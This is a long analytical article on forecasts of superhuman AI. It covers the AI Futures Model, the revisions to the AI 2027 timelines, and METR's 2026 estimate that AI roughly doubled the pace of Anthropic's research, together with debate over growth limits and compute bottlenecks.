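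Discussions of what went wrong with the 2050 median often focus on algorithmic progress. Later estimates for language models suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over ten years, that would cut the requirement by a factor of about 33,000, compared with a factor of 16 if it halved every two and a half years. But faster algorithmic progress can't fully explain Cotra's change of mind, because she didn't include a simple increase in that rate among the main reasons she gave in 2022.

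Two later models support the idea that the growth rates were a large part of the problem. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE kept Cotra's way of estimating the training requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. They divide research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE's median settings give 2034.

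Cotra's estimate of the computing power required is harder to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the computation a brain uses is weak evidence of how much a machine of a very different design would need. Nobody can settle that before such a machine exists. Cotra's report was less reliable on the date than on the importance of computing power, which it correctly treated as a main driver of progress when many people doubted that scaling up neural networks would produce general abilities.

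### Why growth might slow around 2030

Forecasts of superhuman AI near 2030 often rest on the argument that the growth behind recent progress can't last. AI has improved quickly because companies have rapidly increased their computing power, spending and research staff, none of which can keep growing at recent rates for long. If this growth produces superhuman AI, it will probably do so before it slows, so the chance of a breakthrough in any given year is higher now than it will be later. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has made an influential version of this argument, in which the limits on growth become serious sometime between 2028 and 2032.

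Suppose superhuman AI, if it has not already arrived, has a 12% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 5% chance in each year after that. The chance that it does not arrive by the end of 2030 is 0.88^4, or 60%, so the chance that it does is 40%. Five more years at 5% raise the total to 54% by the end of 2035.

| Yearly chance | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
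| 12% throughout | 40% | 68% | 2032 |
| 12% to 2028, then 5% | 30% | 46% | After 2035 |
| 12% to 2030, then 5% | 40% | 54% | 2034 |
| 12% to 2032, then 5% | 40% | 60% | 2032 |

The most likely single year is 2027 in every row, because superhuman AI can first arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived in any earlier one. If it has not arrived by the start of 2031, the probability that it arrives by the end of 2035 is 47% with a constant yearly chance of 12%, but only 23% if the yearly chance has fallen to 5%. Its failure to arrive by 2030 would therefore be a reason to move the forecast back by many years.

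Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. Most of this money is for data centres, though not all of it is for AI. If investment kept growing at 77% a year, it would reach $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $7.1 trillion in 2030, which is more than a fifth of the current output of the United States. Companies could plausibly reach the 2028 figure if revenue keeps rising, but the 2030 figure would require something close to a wartime economy.

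Electricity supply also suggests that growth must slow. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, with about 946 megawatts. If the largest site doubled in size every year, it would need about 15 gigawatts in 2030 and 480 gigawatts in 2035, roughly the average electricity use of the whole United States. A company can spread its training over several sites, but it would still need power stations that nobody has built. These figures are compatible with a slowdown at any time in Todd's window.

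Others expect the slowdown at somewhat different dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that growth in computing power would likely slow around 2029. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". If he is right, the second row of the table is more accurate than the third.

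In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for the AI Futures Project that progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He reasoned that AI companies had begun to increase their use of reinforcement learning very quickly in 2024, from a small base, but once it took up most of their training computation, they could no longer increase it faster than their total computing power. Progress has not slowed so far. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that benchmark trends have sped up since Kokotajlo's forecast. This is evidence against a slowdown having already begun in 2026, but it has little bearing on limits on money and power that would apply later.

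The forecast also depends on how much progress would slow. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, fourfold from hardware and 2.5-fold from better software. If hardware growth drops to 1.5-fold and software keeps its pace, effective compute still grows 3.75-fold a year. This is a little under 60% of the earlier rate on the logarithmic scale that forecasters use for AI progress. A yearly chance of 12% would then fall to about 7%, and the total chance by the end of 2035 would be 58%. The drop to 5% assumes that software slows as well, which is reasonable because researchers need computing power for their experiments and companies could no longer expand their research staff so quickly.

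Research labor might grow even faster after 2030 if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, because companies would no longer have to recruit people to get more research done. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses this possibility to argue against the idea that scarce computing power would hold AI back. Roughly half of the growth in effective compute since 2020 came from better algorithms, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster would make AI as a whole improve about five times as fast, even with no additional chips. The tenfold increase is the weak step in this argument because algorithms improve through experiments, which also need chips. A thousand automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

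### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its current model, published in December 2025, to estimate how far such feedback could go. The model simulates how AI automates software research at one leading AI company. Each run uses different values for the uncertain inputs, so many runs produce a spread of dates. The formulas stay the same throughout, but the project divides the process into three stages.

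The coding automation stage ends with the automated coder. The original version of the model extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough, in the forecaster's judgment, for AI to do all of a company's coding. It projects the horizon based on effective compute rather than calendar time, so the horizon grows more slowly if the company's computing power does, and faster if AI speeds up research.

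In the model's next stage, AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, and better taste makes each one more valuable. The stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, at which point the AI is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The stage is short if AI's taste was already good when coding became fully automated and companies have enough computing power to run the experiments their automated coders prepare.

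In the final stage AI does all the research, and the question becomes whether progress feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate. The model describes software efficiency, S, with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

R is research effort, the number of experiments multiplied by the taste of whoever chooses them. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If R stays constant, growth slows as the software level S rises, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. But better software also produces AI with better taste, which raises R. If, as a simplification, R rises in proportion to S^k while computing power stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to S^(k−β). If k is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If k is smaller, progress slows and needs more chips to continue.

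With the median settings of December 2025, k was the smaller of the two. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the AI speed-up to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings got faster. The older model behind *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the first five take about 17 months in total at a ratio of 0.7, and almost four years at a ratio of 1.2.

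The AI Futures Project says that only some of the numbers in its model come from data.

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its doubling time | METR's data, with each forecaster choosing a doubling time |
| Horizon needed to automate all coding | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last | Judgement, mainly on theoretical grounds |
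| Future computing power and staff | Past growth, with an expected slowdown |
| How much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's | The forecasters' estimate |
| How fast AI's taste improves | Comparison with how quickly AI crossed the human range on other measures |
| How quickly ideas become harder to find | The forecasters' estimate, which they call fairly aggressive |

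The judgements can shift a forecast by years. Kokotajlo wondered whether the time horizon needed to automate coding, at 80% reliability, was one month or a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, or just over ten doublings. At four months per doubling, this single input changes the forecast by about three and a half years.

The last step to the 2030 claim is weaker still. The model converts AI's skill at AI research into general ability, using a conversion that its makers describe as very rough. A date for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) therefore assumes that a system able to do the best AI research will soon be as good as the best lawyers, historians and managers. The model also leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and it treats data as if it kept pace with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, thought that leaving out chip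 automation made the later stages look too slow and that the treatment of data probably made the dates look too early. The model does not cover robots, so it gives no date for physical tasks.

### Faster-than-exponential growth

The most criticized input is the shape of the time-horizon trend. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, even before AI helps with research. Lifland gave this a 45% chance in the original model.

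The shape of the trend makes a large difference. A horizon of 12 hours that doubles every four months reaches one working year in about 30 months and a thousand working years in 69. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches those lengths in 22 and 34 months. It becomes infinite after 40 months, since 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. The horizon needed for an automated coder and the trend's starting point then barely affect the forecast.

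In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, objected that the forecasters had little evidence for such a curve and that it fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. A curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date also produces an early forecast almost regardless of how capable AI is today. A reader commenting on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* suspected that the path to human planning contains hidden transitions that no smooth curve can represent.

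The forecasters' main reply is that the trend must eventually bend upward. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, there will be no length at which its success rate drops to half, so its horizon will be infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. Intuitively, doublings may also get easier, because a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. The forecasters accepted that anyone who confidently rejects superexponential growth should consider superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely.

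This reply shows that the curve must bend at some point if AI surpasses people at everything, but not that it will bend in the next few years. Under Kokotajlo's own settings in December 2025, assuming a purely exponential trend delayed his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, an exponential trend gave 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. The shape of the curve therefore makes much less difference to the forecast if the recent rate continues.

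Measurements so far fit a one-time increase in the speed of AI progress better than continuous acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three measures had clearly sped up, including METR's time horizon. For those three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. The speed-up seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kokotajlo also leaned against seeing it as the start of continuous acceleration, because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and nobody expects those to become infinite.

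### From AI 2027 to the later dates of December 2025

The forecasters behind this model have repeatedly moved their forecast dates, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. They publish their reasons, so readers can see how much of each change came from new evidence.

| Published | Threshold | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
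| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman coder is harder to build than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is harder still, so the rows understate how far the dates moved forward during 2026.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the date because he still considered 2027 the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than roughly 80% of possible outcomes. The forecasting company FutureSearch,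 which helped with the timeline, gave early dates less weight than the rest of the team did, according to its own piece, also titled *AI 2027*.

The December 2025 model gave much later dates. With median settings, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks the five years down as follows:

- about two years because AI that falls short of full automation speeds up research less than the old model assumed
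- about one year because computing power and staff would grow more slowly
- about one year because the old model had ignored the computing power that experiments need
- about one year from new values for other inputs, mostly concerning the time horizon

The two-year item was partly a correction of mistakes. The old model left out the fact that software research gets harder as it advances, so in that model a permanent doubling of research speed doubled the rate of progress forever. It also had a bug in its calculation of how much AI would help on the way to full automation. Very little of the five years came from disappointing AI results. Lifland's personal forecast moved by only about two years, because he had distrusted the old model and put his own median at 2030 rather than the model's December 2028.

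Many newspapers reported a much longer delay. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article relaying a Guardian story, compared 2027 with a new forecast of the early 2030s for autonomous coding, although 2027 was the old most likely year and the new forecast was a median. The article mentioned that 2027 had been the "most likely" estimate and that other team members had later dates, but it still made the comparison. The forecasters complained that the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror made the same error. In the invented distribution used earlier to explain medians, this error would create a four-year delay for a forecaster who had not changed her mind.

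### The revisions of 2026

By April 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four reasons. It had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Both men had also shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Finally, Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needed from three years to one.

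That last change is a judgement about the target. Lowering the target from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, which is about a third of his total shift of about a year and a half. The faster doubling time is better supported, since METR's data showed it directly.

The August update barely changed the dates but reduced the model's dependence on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite horizon does, so they added two other ways to set the target. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1. If, hypothetically, AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubled every five months, engineers would be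 ten times as fast, an excess of 9, after a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. In a crude version that the AI Futures Project had worked out in December, the leading AI companies' annual revenue starts at about $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold each year and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is close to the size of the world economy, so by then either AI will be doing most of the world's work or growth will have slowed. The forecasters give the method little weight because every earlier fast-growing industry eventually levelled off.

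Three months later, on 10 November, they published *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. All of them now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The largest single reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. The speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in July the team's update to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found progress running at about 75% of the scenario's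 pace.

To turn the speed-up into dates, they used several methods.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
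| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But several of them rely on the same few facts about Anthropic, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one of the dates is too early.

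The February 2027 date also comes from an unusual group of simulations. The model had given what happened a probability of under 4%, so keeping only the runs that matched it selected those with the most extreme settings. In these runs, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. Those settings may be correct, but if the model is wrong in some other way, the runs match the present for the wrong reasons and are a poor guide to 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

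The measurement is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI is responsible for the same share, AI's contribution is about 1.2, roughly in line with the model's forecast. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the November revision reflected evidence the forecasters should have taken into account months earlier. He also warns that when growth is accelerating, a small error in estimating the acceleration can cause a large error in the predicted date.

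The limits on money and electricity matter much more if the 1.7-fold speed-up is too high. If it is about right, AI would take over AI research before spending or electricity becomes scarce, and the drop in the yearly chance after 2030 would come too late to affect the date much. If the speed-up is nearer 1.2, full automation could be delayed until the years when computing power grows more slowly, and each further delay would then slow the next step too.

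## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside measurement so far of how much AI is speeding up AI research. It found a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, the only company it studied, and this result did the most to move the AI Futures Project's dates to 2027. Other evidence comes from company statements, staff surveys, controlled trials and tests on real research tasks. Some of it suggests a much smaller effect, partly because it measures something different.

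### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

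METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so some other input would have to increase greatly to speed it up, according to the translation of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

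This figure depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in its Haiku 5.5 technical report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The rise to 1.9 comes from added data, so it doesn't show that research sped up further in the weeks between the two publications.

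The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty in the benchmarks. Changing the assumed distribution gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR judged that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

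When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the earlier rate of improvement too low and the 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case Anthropic's own series is the better guide to its progress. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. That judgement drew partly on evidence METR could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with the figure.

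### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

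The 80% applies to the increase over the old rate, so a factor of 1.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, from AI alone. If the true factor is 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected for 2026, according to thezvi. The measurement could therefore match forecasts made before the report or be well above them, depending on which models belong in the comparison.

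Most of this speed-up comes from AI helping human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to do all of that work without people. A doubled pace therefore shows that AI has become a very useful research tool, but not how much longer companies will need human researchers.

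### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR says the removed evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

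The redactions weaken the 80% figure more than the 1.9 figure, because outsiders can compare public benchmark scores with METR's trend but can't check how METR divided the credit among AI, hiring and better ideas. They also have to trust METR's independence. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies by criticizing redactions.

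Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and added that it might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to Brinsa. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate its progress instead.

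### Personal productivity, company progress and AI's share of the work

Published figures for how much AI helps AI research range from 26% to a factor of 12. Much of this spread arises because the figures measure three different quantities.

| Quantity | What it compares | Figure from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal productivity | One person's output with and without AI | About 12 times, in staff polls of October 2026 |
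| Company progress | How fast the company's models improve now and in the past | 1.9 times, on AECI |
| Share of work | Tasks led by AI and tasks led by people | 26% led by Claude in August 2026 |

The factor of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack chat, in which staff voted by emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. A few months earlier they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

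Even if everyone at Anthropic really were 12 times as productive, its models might improve only about twice as fast. Suppose staff work takes up a fraction p of the time a research project needs, and the rest goes on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

project speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

If p is 0.5, the project goes 1.71 times as fast when s is 6 and 1.85 times as fast when s is 12, so doubling the staff's productivity adds only 8% to the pace of the project. However high s gets, the project can't go more than twice as fast unless the waiting time changes. The result depends heavily on p. If p is 0.9 and s is 12, the project goes 5.7 times as fast. The formula also assumes that people carry on with the same projects. In practice, they can run more experiments side by side or use the time they save to choose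 better ones. The researcher who now tries more ideas was describing that kind of change.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of the staff's claim. AI would make employees four times as productive if the company were indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee do all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, four times as fast. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached this level. An engineer who writes a program in a tenth of the time may sincerely report a tenfold gain, even though programming takes up only part of the week and nobody would have bothered to write some of the programs before.

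AI's share of the work can overstate or understate how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Someone still had to decide what the code should do and whether it was right, so this didn't remove 80% of all the work in research, which would have made research five times as fast. AI can also do only a small share of the work by itself and still speed up research a lot by helping people with other tasks.

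Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure responsibility for whole pieces of research. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. The two figures don't form a trend, because the survey counted any task an engineer could hand over, while the index measures how much AI research Claude leads. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the index's ratings, so the ratings may reflect some of the same misjudgements that the index should detect.

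If Claude did its 26% in no time and gave no other help, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the speedup that METR estimates must come from help with the other 74%, which fits staff telling METR that AI mainly assists people.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates the share and predicts that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028, while a logistic curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026. The last few percent could take much longer than either curve implies if they include the decisions that AI handles worst.

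OpenAI defines its milestones by the kind of work AI can do rather than by a percentage. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own measurements, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

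### Controlled trials and unpublished research questions

Randomized trials give better evidence about productivity than self-reports. METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues ran one in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

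The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, since AI models have improved enormously since the trial. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant. They thought their tasks had taken 80% as long as without AI, but the true figure was 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's polled factor from 12 to 8, which is still a very large gain. For the true factor to be about 2, the staff would have to be wrong by much more than the programmers were, or their answers would have to reflect something different, such as their speed at the tasks for which AI is most useful.

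In early 2026, METR reported newer data on software developers. Those from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less. But by then many developers refused to do some tasks without AI, so the experiment lost the cases where AI probably helped most, and this problem grows as AI becomes more useful. METR considered the results unreliable, thought they probably understated the speedup, and decided to change the design.

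Tests on whole research projects have found a weakness in AI agents' judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, so the agents couldn't have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

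Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at such work. Researchers judging an AI's attempt at their own question may also be unusually strict. Still, the result fits METR's finding that AI helps most with carrying out research and much less with the parts that need the best judgement. The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste as separate stages for the same reason.

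### Flat results on real internal tasks

The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes that AI has begun to speed up AI research in the way these forecasts require. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as showing little or no improvement, even though its newer models score higher on benchmarks. These tasks come from the company's actual work, so they require more context and have less clear success criteria than most benchmark tasks. If AI is improving on benchmarks but hardly improving at the work of AI researchers, benchmark trends are a poor guide to when it will replace those researchers.

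OpenAI's measurements support part of this argument. In October 2026 its agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, and OpenAI found that its own progress had sped up only slightly. If very good coding agents automatically doubled the pace of progress, OpenAI should have seen that doubling too.

But a flat success rate on one company's tasks is weaker evidence than it appears, because it measures what AI completes by itself, and most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from people working with AI. A researcher with twenty agents could get much more done even if each agent failed at more than half of its tasks, as long as it left behind useful code or failed quickly enough for someone to try again. Task sets can also hide progress. If most of the remaining failures depend on one missing skill, the success rate might stay level for months and then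 jump.

METR and Naam are therefore mostly measuring different things. METR's 1.9 measures how fast Anthropic's models gain points on well-specified tasks, while the results Naam emphasizes measure the share of realistic research tasks that OpenAI's models can do. Both could be right, since AI could be doubling the speed at which companies improve at checkable tasks while real research tasks improve slowly. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified work. It lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration, but also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

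They disagree more directly about what happens next. For AI to surpass the best experts at every non-robotic task by 2030, gains on checkable tasks have to lead to gains on tasks that aren't checkable. If Naam's reading is correct and results on real tasks stay flat through several more generations of models, the forecasts for 2027 will be wrong even if AECI keeps rising at its new pace. One company's results over less than a year can't yet show whether Naam is right.

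### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Doubling the pace of AI research would bring forecasts forward even if the pace never increased again. If superhuman AI needs another five years of progress at the historical rate, and research now runs at twice that rate, it would arrive in two and a half years. Forecasts of around 2027 also assume that each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which would shorten that time further.

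| What happens to the pace after each historical year's worth of progress | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It falls by 20% | 49 months |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 30 months |
| It rises by 20% | 22 months |
| It doubles | 12 months |

In the last row, one historical year of progress takes six months, the next takes three, and so on, so the total never exceeds a year however much progress is left. METR's single estimate doesn't show which row applies, since it compares one average rate with another. METR found signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which supports the lower rows. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes clear that the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year also requires the acceleration to compound.

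Computing power for experiments is the most likely obstacle. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, extra researchers soon run short of chips and achieve little. When it is above 1, they can largely make up for the shortage, for example by designing smaller experiments or thinking harder before running one. A standard formula with equal weights on researchers and chips gives these results when the number of chips stays fixed:

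| Elasticity | Speed-up with 10 times the research labour | Speed-up with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With ten times as much labour, the rows differ by a factor of less than three, so it is hard to distinguish them using the measurements so far. But with a thousand times as much, which automated researchers could plausibly supply, they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. If the elasticity is 0.5, the feedback would stop at about twice the old speed, which is close to where METR thinks Anthropic already is.

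In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two could replace each other fairly easily. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as models grow, they found that a shortage of either one holds back research. The answer depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models. The data also come from years when nearly all the researchers were human.

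METR's newer evidence is more favourable to continued acceleration. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside economists can't test it. The conclusion also covers only a year, which limits its use in forecasts about 2030.

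### Who changed their minds after the report

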